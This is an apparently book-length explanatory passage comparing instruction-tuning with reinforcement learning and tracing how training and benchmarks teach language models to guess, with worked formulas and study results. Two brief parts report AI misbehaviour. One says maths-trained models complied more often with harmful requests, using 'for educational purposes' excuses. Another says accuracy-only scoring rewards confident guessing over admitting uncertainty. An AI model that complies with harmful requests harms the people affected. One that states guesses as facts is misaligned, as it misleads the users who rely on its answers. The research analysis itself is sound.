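The starting model can already read unfamiliar instructions. One explanation for Chu and colleagues' results is that instruction-tuning damages this ability more than reinforcement learning does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal studied this kind of loss in their 2025 paper *RL's Razor*. According to Lin and colleagues' summary of the paper, instruction-tuning causes more forgetting and shifts the model's output distribution further, while reinforcement learning stays closer to the starting model because it is on-policy.

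The earlier example with three answers shows why. The model gives good answer A a probability of 0.60, good answer B 0.38 and wrong answer C 0.02. The smallest change that makes every answer good is to drop C and keep A and B in the same proportion, at about 0.61 and 0.39. The KL divergence from the starting model is then

log(1/0.98) ≈ 0.02

Instruction-tuning on a demonstration of B moves the model towards giving B every time. This would also make every answer good, but the divergence would be

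log(1/0.38) ≈ 0.97

which is nearly fifty times as large. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for either good answer stops changing the model once all its answers earn the same reward, so it has much less reason to move that far. It may not find the closest solution exactly, but it usually has no need to abandon A.

If distance from the starting model is the cause, penalising that distance should make instruction-tuning generalise better. Lin and colleagues tried a penalty that grows with the squared change in the model's parameters. On Sokoban, a moderate penalty raised Llama's success with numbered commands from zero to 51%, but lowered its success with the original commands from 92% to 81%. The penalty helped much less in the card game, where even the weakest one lowered success under the training rule from 71% to 56% and raised it under the 11, 12 and 13 rule only from zero to 4%.

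Distance from the original model therefore seems to explain some of the failure to follow new instructions, but staying close to it doesn't teach a model to solve harder problems. Lin and colleagues also tested a KL penalty, but two rows of those Sokoban results are identical for Llama and Qwen on all eight measures. At least one pair is probably a copying error, so the results with the other penalty are safer to use.

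### Instruction-tuning as reinforcement learning with an odd reward

In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) attribute instruction-tuning's weaker generalisation to its loss function. They show that instruction-tuning has the same form as reinforcement learning with an unusual reward.

Reinforcement learning moves the model's parameters in the direction

average of r(x, y) · ∇log p(y | x), over answers y that the model generates

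where ∇ means the gradient. Instruction-tuning moves them in the direction ∇log p(y* | x), where y* is the demonstration. No sampling takes place, but the same quantity can be written as a sum over all possible answers. Let m(y) be 1 if y is identical to the demonstration and 0 otherwise. Then

∇log p(y* | x) = Σ m(y) · ∇log p(y | x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by p(y | x) gives

∇log p(y* | x) = Σ p(y | x) · [m(y) / p(y | x)] · ∇log p(y | x)

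A sum weighted by p(y | x) is an average over answers that the model generates, so this matches the reinforcement learning formula with a reward of

r(x, y) = m(y) / p(y | x)

The model is rewarded only for the demonstrated answer, and the reward is larger the less likely the model was to give that answer. The reward is 2.6 if the probability was 0.38, and 100 if it was 0.01. Wu and colleagues argue that this makes training unstable and causes the model to overfit to rare exact matches.

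The model would generate that answer only once in a hundred attempts, which offsets the reward of 100. The average push on the demonstration's score is 1 − p, which is never more than 1. Instruction-tuning still gives far more weight than reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 to answers to which the model assigns a low probability.

Wu and colleagues' correction, called dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), is to multiply the loss by the probability, which cancels the division. They do this for each token, because the probability of a whole answer is tiny. (A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have a combined probability of about 2 in 10 billion.) With n tokens in the demonstration, the new loss is

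DFT loss = −Σ qᵢ · log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to n

Here qᵢ is the model's current probability for token i, which the gradient calculation treats as a fixed number. This changes the push on each demonstrated token's score from 1 − p to p(1 − p):

| Probability of the demonstrated token | Push in instruction-tuning | Push in DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
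| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

DFT gives almost no weight to tokens to which the model assigns a very low probability. This should help when those tokens are mistakes or one writer's odd phrasing, but it should also make it harder to teach the model something new.

DFT also favours common answers. Because p · ∇log p equals ∇p, it maximises the probability of the demonstrated token instead of the logarithm of that probability. In the earlier case where 60 of 100 writers gave answer A and 40 gave B, instruction-tuning would train the model to match those proportions, but DFT would train it to always give A.

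Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 maths demonstrations and tested them on five sets of maths problems. Instruction-tuning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy from 21.3% to 23.6%, while DFT raised it from the same starting point to 37.2%. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1.0% before training, 6.3% after instruction-tuning and 11.0% after DFT. On one set of olympiad problems, instruction-tuning lowered the smallest Qwen model's accuracy from 15.9% to 12.6%, while DFT raised it to 27.1%.

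These are large differences from a one-line change to the loss, and Wu and colleagues also report gains in programming and on maths problems with images. But the maths tests cover the same subject as the training data, so they show that the model learned that subject better, not that it can adapt to new rules. The researchers also sampled answers without reducing the model's randomness, so DFT may have gained some accuracy just by making the model surer of its usual choices. The training data came from a collection that later work found to be a poor source of demonstrations.

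### Better demonstrations and longer training

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of data and training length without changing the instruction-tuning loss. Their main dataset had 20,480 maths problems with long worked solutions from Qwen3-32B, and a program had checked the final answers. They trained the base model Qwen3-14B on these problems and tested it on mathematics and other subjects.

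After one epoch, the model showed the usual pattern of a large improvement in mathematics, much smaller improvements in science and programming, and a decline in following precise instructions. When training continued for eight epochs, scores in several other subjects dipped, recovered and then rose above the base model's. The model's answers became very long around the time of the dip and got shorter as the scores recovered.

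More epochs usually mean more updates to the model, so Ren and colleagues also compared three schedules with 640 updates each:

| Training | Competition maths | Programming | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| All the examples, once | 48.0% | 45.4% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| An eighth of the examples, eight times | 61.7% | 51.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
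| All the examples, eight times | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |

The middle two schedules used the same total number of examples, counting repeats, and the one with more repetition worked better. A model can get better at new problems even as it recites more of its training text, and these tests measured only performance on new problems. With a higher learning rate that never fell, however, 16 epochs lowered scores in most subjects, including mathematics.

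The choice of demonstrations mattered at least as much. Ren and colleagues also trained on human-written solutions to the same maths questions, taken from NuminaMath. Wu and colleagues had used an earlier, related collection. The human-written solutions were short and often skipped steps. Training on them for eight epochs lowered the programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%, and even a standard maths score fell from 77.8% to 74.8%. Training on short solutions by Qwen3-32B to the same questions raised both scores slightly, to 40.3% and 82.4%.

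They also trained the model on Countdown, an arithmetic game much like GeneralPoints. Training on long demonstrations of trying an approach, checking it and going back when it failed raised the competition maths score from 14.7% to 41.7% and the science score from 44.1% to 53.0%. The game contains no science, so the model probably learned a way of working through problems that carried over. The effect depended on the base model. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse after training on the main maths dataset, and kept writing long answers.

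This kind of transfer can also be harmful. After training on long maths solutions, the models complied with harmful requests more often. In 67.3% of their responses to such requests, they used phrases such as "for educational purposes" to justify complying, compared with 6.3% for the base model and 31.0% after training on the short solutions.

Ren and colleagues briefly compared instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning, using the same questions, base model and number of updates. Instruction-tuning did better on all five reasoning tests, and results on general abilities were mixed. They don't claim instruction-tuning is better overall, because the two runs used different amounts of compute. The instruction-tuned model also learned from a larger model's solutions, while the model trained with reinforcement learning had to find its own.

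### Matching the number of answers

A reinforcement learning run generates several answers to every question, whereas an instruction-tuning dataset usually has one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested whether this explains the gap. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths questions and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning with eight answers per question raised the average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. They then built instruction-tuning datasets that matched the reinforcement learning run in different ways:

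| What they matched | Number of examples | Result on other reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | about 15,000 | Worse than reinforcement learning |
| Questions solved at least once during reinforcement learning | about 10,000 | Better than the row above, but still behind |
| Correct answers | about 39,000 | Slightly behind reinforcement learning |
| All answers, right and wrong | about 138,000 | About as good or better |

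The last dataset is odd because about 71% of its answers were wrong and the model learned to reproduce them. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong answers still contain many correct steps. That may be true of long maths solutions, but it wouldn't justify training on wrong answers to factual questions.

The source of the training answers also affected generalisation. With one correct answer per question, training on answers from a copy of the base model that had already gone through reinforcement learning led to better generalisation than training on answers from the larger Qwen3-14B. A mixture with 30% from Qwen3-14B was better still. In the largest dataset, the best mixture was 90% from the reinforcement-learning model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, and training on it worked better than reinforcement learning.

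To find out what the extra answers added, the researchers had another model label the methods used in each solution. It found 138 methods, many of them rare. Larger datasets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often and more successfully in other subjects. This supports the idea that the extra data teaches more ways to solve problems, although the evidence depends on one model's labels.

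Reinforcement learning may also generalise better because it filters its training questions automatically. In the second row of the table, dropping about 5,000 questions that the model never solved improved generalisation. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the version of reinforcement learning that Hou and colleagues used, has a similar effect because it compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers count as better than average and the wrong ones as worse. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, attributes part of reinforcement learning's advantage to this focus on questions of medium difficulty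 and proposes filtering instruction-tuning data to narrow the gap.

Hou and colleagues' average also partly reflects how well models format their answers. After training on Qwen3-14B's answers, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where guessing would get about 10%. This suggests that the scoring program often couldn't find a usable answer. The base model scored only 9.2%, so some of the rise to 45.7% after reinforcement learning probably came from better formatting. On a test of planning, instruction-tuning on the reinforcement-learning model's answers scored 58.0%, compared with 50.1% for reinforcement learning.

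### Comparisons that use preferences

The reinforcement learning described so far in this section used rewards that a program could calculate. The best-known test using rewards based on preferences is *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), which compared instruction-tuning with RLHF on summarising text and following instructions. RLHF did better on unfamiliar inputs, and its advantage grew as those inputs became less like the training data, but its answers were much less varied.

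We would expect the RLHF objective to reduce variety. If a reward model scores A 0.2 points above B, and β = 0.1, the best solution for the model that gives A 60% of the time and B 38% multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. A's share of the two good answers rises from 61% to 92%, so users will rarely see B, even though labellers may hardly care which answer they get.

For preference-based training, the study by Kirk and colleagues supports a narrower version of the claim that reinforcement learning generalises better. They measured the quality of answers according to a judge, which is close to what RLHF trains for. They didn't test whether the model followed new rules when a task's rules changed.

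There is less evidence on DPO. Wu and colleagues compared it with other methods on maths problems, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They report that DFT did better than DPO and at least as well as PPO and GRPO, but the comparison doesn't test generalisation to a different kind of task. The on-policy explanation also applies less clearly to DPO, which trains on a fixed set of answers.

### How much of the gap comes from the loss

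Data accounts for most of the gap between instruction-tuning and reinforcement learning in the cases where researchers have changed only the data. In Lin and colleagues' Sokoban test, varied prompts raised instruction-tuning's score with numbered commands from zero to 89%, compared with 69% for reinforcement learning. In their card game, demonstrations with reasoning raised it from 6% to 86%, compared with 80% for reinforcement learning. The training loss was the same throughout, so it can't be the reason for the original failures, although it rewards reproducing one answer and did not prevent them.

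Training length can make a similar difference. In Ren and colleagues' three schedules, one epoch on all the examples raised the science score by 2.7 points and eight epochs raised it by 19.2. A researcher who stopped after the first epoch would conclude that instruction-tuning barely generalises. Short training doesn't explain Chu and colleagues' results, however, because their models got worse under the new rules as instruction-tuning continued. More training helps if the demonstrations teach something that carries over to new problems, but it also strengthens any shortcut they teach.

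DFT made a large difference with the same demonstrations, which is the strongest evidence that the loss itself matters. But none of these studies varied the loss, the data and the training length together, so we can't quantify how much each contributes. DFT's advantage might shrink with clean, varied demonstrations, because they would contain fewer bad tokens to ignore.

Reinforcement learning also has a practical advantage that does not appear when the datasets are matched. The model produces its own answers, many per question, and training concentrates on questions it can sometimes solve. Lin and colleagues and Hou and colleagues sought the same benefits for instruction-tuning by using answers from models already trained with reinforcement learning. Their results show that instruction-tuning can pass on what those models learned, but a developer without such a model would still need another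 source of good answers. None of these results shows that preferences would meet that need for a task with no automatic check.

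## Why correct answers could teach a model to make things up

A model can learn a method for making 24 from four cards, but it can't work out the title of a film that its training text never mentioned. In April 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a talk at UC Berkeley that demonstrations containing facts missing from a model's training text teach it to hallucinate, even if every demonstration is true. Goldberg's essay from the same month restates the argument at greater length, and The Decoder, an AI news site, reported on the talk.

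The argument concerns questions that a model has to answer from memory, such as what commonly causes flu. Goldberg sets aside requests for translations or summaries, because the prompt already contains the facts, and requests for stories, which don't have to be true.

### The film about Han Solo

Schulman pictures a base model as containing a graph of facts from its original training. Fine-tuning then teaches it a function that turns those facts into answers. Suppose a demonstration asks for the genre of Star Wars and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". The base model can already produce that fact, so it learns only to give the correct answer when it has one.

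Another demonstration asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the answer is "Solo". If the film is missing from the original training text, nothing in the graph leads to that answer. What the model can learn from the example is to name a film whether or not it has the fact. (The example is a little unlucky, since anyone could guess this title from the question.)

The person who wrote the two demonstrations can't tell them apart, because both answers are true and annotators don't know which facts a particular model can produce. *KARL* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, similarly points out that developers have to question each model extensively and make new labels for when it should say "I don't know", because models differ in what they know.

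The instruction-tuning loss then pushes the model towards answering. Suppose the model initially gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.50 on the Han Solo question, and gives "Solo" and nine other titles 0.05 each. By the gradient rule from the earlier example with three answers, the demonstration pushes the score of "Solo" up by 0.95 and the score of each other title down by 0.05, but it pushes "I don't know" down by 0.50, ten times as much as any of those titles. On the Star Wars question, where the model might give "Sci-Fi" 0.90 and "I don't know" 0.05, the push against "I don't know" is only 0.05. These probabilities are made up, but it follows from the formula that the more probable "I don't know" is to begin with, the harder the demonstration pushes it down.

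So far the damage is limited to one question, and Goldberg sees two possible outcomes. The model may memorise the pair, which he considers harmless but not very useful, because a developer wants the model to answer questions that aren't in the training data. Or it may generalise, in which case it has learned to make things up. Generalising is therefore the harmful outcome here, although in the card game it was the goal and memorising was the failure.

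Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, had put the argument in terms of probability in December 2021, in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. ("Behaviour cloning" is another name for training on demonstrations.) Let h be something the annotator knew and the model doesn't, and let x be the answer. The best the model can do to imitate the annotator is to give x the probability

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) · P(h), summed over everything h might be

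This is equivalent to picking h at random, with the probabilities the model assigns to each possibility, and answering as if the guess were an observed fact. Suppose there are ten equally likely titles and the annotator always names the right one. A model that imitates the annotator as well as possible names each title 10% of the time, in the same confident tone, and never says "I don't know". It is wrong nine times out of ten, even though answering this way minimises the expected loss on such questions.

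A developer could in principle avoid this by putting everything the annotator knows into the prompt. Gao considers that impractical, because people rely on so much that they never state. If the developer leaves something out, the model guesses without indicating that anything is missing.

### Withholding known facts, and copying a stronger model

The same mismatch can also teach a model to withhold a fact it has, if a demonstration answers "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered.

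Suppose annotators can answer 95 questions out of 100 and say "I don't know" to the other five, while the model has the facts for only 60 of the 95. If it imitates them perfectly, it abstains on five questions and guesses on 35. If the annotators can instead answer only 40 questions, all among the 60 the model knows, it abstains on the other 60, including 20 it could have got right. Gao thinks unnecessary abstention is generally less dangerous than guessing, though it can lead people to underestimate the model. The same model could guess in some subjects and abstain unnecessarily in others.

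Schulman and Goldberg both predicted trouble for developers who use a stronger model to write their demonstrations. That model's answers reflect its own knowledge, and the smaller model learns to copy them regardless of what it knows itself:

| | The smaller model has the fact | The smaller model lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger model answers | It learns to use what it knows | It learns to guess |
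| The stronger model abstains | It learns to withhold | It learns to abstain correctly |

Schulman applied this to Alpaca, predicting that a smaller model trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to follow instructions but also hallucinate more. Goldberg expected such imitation to work well for following instructions and badly for questions of fact, with both faults appearing. Gudibande and colleagues found that factual scores fell after imitation training, which fits these predictions but doesn't isolate the cause.

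### Why they expected reinforcement learning to help

Under reinforcement learning, a model that makes up a title will probably be wrong and get a low score. A few lucky guesses may reinforce guessing for a while, but Goldberg expected the model to learn in the long run to rely on its stored knowledge or abstain. Nobody has to find out in advance which facts the model has, because its own right and wrong answers show this during training.

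This only works if something in the model differs between facts it has and facts it lacks. Schulman thought that, at least for simple questions, language models can estimate whether they know the answer. He thought demonstrations could show a model how to express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit an error, and reinforcement learning could teach it when to do so. Goldberg pointed out that a model that never says "I don't know" can't be rewarded for saying it, so some supervised training has to introduce the phrase first. He also warned that the model might then overuse it.

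The scores themselves need care. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is

p − c(1 − p)

This is greater than zero only when

p > c / (1 + c)

| Penalty c | Confidence needed before answering pays | Average score for answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | more than 0% | 0.6 |
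| 1 | more than 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | more than 75% | −0.6 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, even a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers often uses this scoring. Goldberg expected made-up answers to get bad scores, but that isn't enough to discourage guessing here, because "I don't know" gets the same zero. He suggested a better scheme, with very high scores for correct answers, medium-low scores for abstaining and strongly negative scores for errors, but he thought it would be hard to get right.

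*TIAR* (2026), another paper on abstention, describes a method that lets the user choose the confidence, t, required for answering by giving abstentions a reward of 2t − 1. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1, an answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so answering earns a higher average reward than abstaining exactly when p is greater than t.

A developer can also have the model state its confidence and reward it when that confidence is accurate. According to *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, one such method cut the error in models' stated confidence by up to 90% without lowering accuracy. The improvement also carried over to tasks outside the training data.

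Gao also expected reward to encourage calibration, where a model's confidence matches how often it is right. But he worried that the KL penalty is as large for a change that fixes overconfidence as for any other change of the same size. He wanted a penalty that would be small for corrections to confidence and large for other changes.

### Errors that begin in the original training

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech later traced hallucination to a different source, pretraining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), they argue that a base model will produce false statements before fine-tuning, even if all its training text is true.

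Their proof connects writing a valid statement with recognising one. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are random errors. The language model serves as the judge. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong answers. If V is the number of valid answers, then

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of items misjudged) − V/E − δ

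Here δ is the gap between how often the model's output passes the threshold and how often the training text does. It is one measure of poor calibration. Ordinary next-token training tends to keep δ small, because if the gap were large, rescaling some of the probabilities could lower the loss.

Take the birthday of someone the training text never mentions. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore judges every date invalid and misjudges half the items. No date passes the threshold, so δ is zero, and the error rate must be at least

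2 × 0.5 − 2/364 ≈ 0.995

The model's actual error rate, if it always names a date, is 364/365, or about 0.997.

This model is well calibrated, since each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The error appears when it has to produce a single date. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be very bad at predicting text.

Birthdays have no pattern that would let a model infer one from another. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues relate the error rate to the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, they expect the base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen. The full theorem subtracts several corrections from this estimate. The one for sample size is about 12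 percentage points with a million training examples and half a point with a billion.

The result doesn't mean a finished assistant has to hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a question-and-answer database with a calculator, programmed to say "I don't know" to any other question, would never hallucinate. Later training could also teach a language model to abstain, so they needed a separate explanation for why it often fails to.

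### Tests that reward guessing

Their explanation is that developers try to do well on tests that score answers the way the c = 0 row does. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave credit only for a correct result, so "I don't know" earned no credit. On such a test, a model that always guesses when unsure will beat an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty.

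OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the results of two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows apply the penalties from above:

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Score with c = 0 | 22 | 24 |
| Score with c = 1 | −4 | −51 |
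| Score with c = 3 | −56 | −201 |

The usual accuracy score puts o4-mini slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on only 46% of the questions it answered, so with a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, it would have scored higher by abstaining on all of them. But the published scores didn't include a penalty, and a model might answer differently if the instructions mentioned one.

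Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks to state a penalty in each question's instructions. The model should answer only if its confidence is above t, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the same rule as before, solved for the penalty instead of the confidence. (For t = 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) They would rather change the established tests than add special ones for hallucination, which developers can ignore while competing on accuracy.

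The mathematics of guessing is simple and hard to dispute, but it is less certain that benchmarks are the main reason hallucination persists. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that tests don't directly cause hallucinations. Any effect they have comes through developers' decisions about what to train for, and the paper includes no experiment in which a developer changes the scoring and gets a more honest model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) restate the case in *Nature*, in a paper whose title attributes hallucinations to the tests, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

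### Where the two accounts place the cause

Schulman and Goldberg, like Kalai and colleagues, treat hallucination as guessing that training has encouraged, and both groups would reward abstaining more than a wrong answer. They disagree about when training starts to encourage guessing. Schulman and Goldberg attribute it to the demonstrations, because of a mismatch between what the annotator and the model know. Kalai and colleagues find the errors already present in the base model, and say they persist because models are scored on accuracy.

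If Schulman and Goldberg are right, a developer should be able to reduce hallucination by removing demonstrations the model can't support. Kalai and colleagues' account implies that a model with perfectly matched demonstrations could still guess if the developer then trained it for accuracy alone. Schulman and Goldberg see reinforcement learning as the remedy, but in Kalai and colleagues' account it can be part of the problem, depending on the value of c.

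A base model that already gives wrong birthdays may get worse after it learns from demonstrations to answer every question. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. That counts against any general claim that training with rewards produces calibration, though it doesn't test a reward that penalises wrong answers.

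### What the argument takes for granted

A demonstration can certainly contain a fact the model lacks, but experiments are needed to find out what the model learns from it. Goldberg therefore goes too far in saying that his argument, unlike the other cases for reinforcement learning, "provably holds".

Several readers questioned whether the model's knowledge stays fixed. One understood Schulman to be discussing small-scale fine-tuning, which might adjust only the last few layers. If a developer updates every parameter, the reader argued, the model can learn that the film is called *Solo*. Fine-tuning would then resemble the original training, which supposedly doesn't teach a model to lie. Another reader agreed that this would make the model more likely to answer "Solo" next time, as the developer wants, and also doubted that adjusting only the last layers would leave stored facts unchanged.

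The objection is right that full fine-tuning can teach a model the facts it is trained on, and the picture of a fixed graph is too simple. But learning one film's title doesn't teach the model the titles of other films it has never read about, whereas a habit of naming a film could affect its answers about all of them. The comparison with the original training doesn't support the objection much either, since Kalai and colleagues show that the original training also produces confident errors.

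The argument also applies better to isolated facts than to skills. A third reader cited a talk by OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who reportedly said that GPT-4 could add two 40-digit numbers but made mistakes when adding a 40-digit number to a 25-digit one, and that fine-tuning had improved its arithmetic. Correct demonstrations can teach addition because the same procedure works for every pair of numbers, but there is no such procedure for working out film titles or birthdays.

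The habit may also not generalise. A model might learn to answer only questions close to those in the demonstrations, or a few unknown facts among thousands of known ones might have too little effect to matter. The experiments that vary the share of unknown facts test this.

Reinforcement learning, finally, needs a scorer that can tell true answers from false ones. Suppose the scorer catches only a fraction d of wrong answers and gives the rest full marks. Answering then pays when

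p > 1 − 1 / [d(1 + c)]

With c = 3 and a perfect scorer, this gives the same 75% confidence threshold as before. The threshold drops to 50% if the scorer catches half the wrong answers, and to zero if it catches a quarter, so guessing is then always worthwhile despite the heavy penalty.

Schulman acknowledged that scoring answers is hard. A long answer is rarely all wrong, but it might contain one mistake in 100 lines of code or mislead the reader without stating anything false. Raters may lack the information they need to check a claim, and he said that RLHF relied on their approval, on "what's convincing, what sounds right". Comparisons also gave OpenAI's reward model little information about how much worse one answer was than another. Training on such scores gives a model little information about exactly when to abstain. InstructGPT's RLHF version hallucinated more than its instruction-tuned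 version, which suggests that these problems arose in practice.

More checking would help, but Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, says that supervision is most expensive for factual accuracy and honest uncertainty. Schulman suggested having models retrieve and cite sources, as WebGPT did, so that raters have something to check. Kalai and colleagues caution that a test without penalties still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing useful. Schulman also proposed using other AI models to help with training, because labellers were struggling to keep up with the answers they had to judge. That would raise d only on questions where the helper model has the fact or can look it up.

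## Experiments with facts the model does not know

Schulman and Goldberg's argument predicts that a model will make up an answer when it doesn't know one, if its demonstrations contained facts it lacked. Most of the experiments that followed instead measured how many questions a model could answer before fine-tuning but gets wrong afterwards. Researchers call both kinds of error hallucination, but a model could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

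### Four grades of knowledge

Both measurements depend on finding out which facts a model already has. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by asking a base model the same question many times. The model was the middle size of Google's PaLM 2, and the questions came from EntityQuestions, a public set of short factual questions such as where a person was born or who founded a company.

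A base model may not answer a bare question, so each prompt began with four similar questions and their answers. The researchers made ten such prompts per question, each with different examples. For each prompt they recorded the model's top answer, which it gives when it always picks the likeliest token, and 16 more answers with some randomness. That makes 170 answers per question, and more than 15 million in all. They then sorted the questions into four grades:

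| Grade | Rule | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Top answer right with all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Top answer right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Top answer never right, but at least one random answer right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
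| Unknown | All 170 answers wrong | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly. The researchers read 100 answers that failed this test and found that 90 were wrong, while the other 10 were paraphrases or were more or less specific than the reference. Later results also supported the "unknown" grade, since no model got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right after fine-tuning on other questions.

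### Raising the share of unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions each, varying the share of unknown facts from none to all. Every training answer was true. Training ran for 50 epochs, by which time the model reproduced every training answer. The test questions were about different people and places.

Accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose, and longer training widened the drop to as much as 14 points. The models would have failed the unknown test questions anyway, so nearly all of the drop came from questions the base model could answer.

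A dataset with more unknown facts also has fewer known ones, and this shortage might have caused the worse results. To check, the researchers deleted the unknown examples from each dataset and trained on the rest. After 50 epochs, models trained with the unknown examples were clearly worse than those trained without them, but with early stopping the two did almost equally well.

Early stopping here meant keeping the version of the model that did best on a separate set of questions. That version came after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones, so the unknown examples had done little harm.

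The researchers summarised this with a formula, which they fitted to results from every epoch of every run:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the whole training set, and U is the same for unknown examples. Suppose half the training set is unknown, and at the early stopping point K is 0.45 and U is 0.05. The formula gives

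36.9 + 7.3 × 0.45 − 8.3 × 0.05 ≈ 39.8

If training continues until the model has learned everything, K and U are both 0.5, and the formula gives

36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5 − 8.3 × 0.5 = 36.4

The last few known examples add about 0.4 points, and the unknown ones take away about 3.7.

The formula explains 86% of the variation in accuracy, but its prediction for a particular run can be off by a couple of percentage points. It predicts 36.4% for a model trained to the end on a set in which half the facts are unknown, but the actual model scored 38.8%. With early stopping it scored 43.0%, so training to the end lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, slightly more than in the illustration.

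Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that weren't in the training data. For example, a model that learned unknown facts about the locations of places became worse at naming a company's founder. For seven such kinds of question, the fitted formula for accuracy was 36.2 + 3.2 × K − 3.0 × U. With the same illustrative inputs, accuracy drops from 37.5 to 36.3, about a third of the earlier loss.

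### Training on one grade at a time

The most striking result came from models trained on a single grade. The table gives accuracy with early stopping and then after 50 epochs:

| Training questions | Highly known test questions | Maybe known test questions | All test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known only | 98.7% → 98.4% | 60.1% → 58.8% | 40.5% → 40.0% |
| Maybe known only | 98.4% → 97.5% | 69.9% → 68.2% | 43.6% → 43.2% |
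| Weakly known only | 95.0% → 73.5% | 59.2% → 55.8% | 39.2% → 35.4% |
| Unknown only | 95.6% → 55.8% | 52.9% → 36.6% | 37.5% → 25.8% |

The model trained only on unknown facts scored 95.6% at the early-stopping point on facts the base model had known well, but fell to 55.8% later in the same training run. Training on weakly known facts also lowered the score, but by less.

Training on maybe known facts gave the highest overall accuracy, beating training only on highly known facts, because it made the model much better at producing other facts that it only sometimes got right. Demonstrations can therefore improve a model's use of what it already knows as well as teach it a style.

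In a further test, replacing the answers the model did not know with "I don't know" removed the late decline in accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer.

These experiments covered one model and one-line answers. Gekhman and colleagues point out that early stopping may also be harder to use in ordinary instruction-tuning, because a dataset with many tasks may not have a single best stopping point.

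### When a few unknown facts are enough

In the mixed datasets, every kind of question had the same share of unknown facts, so the model always saw some known examples of each kind. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied the share from one kind to another.

The researchers invented 3,000 people with names like Darreus Hsiao, and gave each one a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject. They taught a small base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the biographies of 2,000 of these people by continuing its original next-token training. They used half of those 2,000 for fine-tuning and kept the other half for testing. The remaining 1,000 people were new to the model. Because the researchers chose which biographies the model learned, they did not have to estimate what it knew.

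Fine-tuning lasted three epochs. When every example about one attribute, such as degree subjects, was about new people, the model's accuracy on that attribute for the test people dropped by more than half, even though it had already learned the test people's facts. It also got somewhat worse on the other attributes and on real questions from EntityQuestions.

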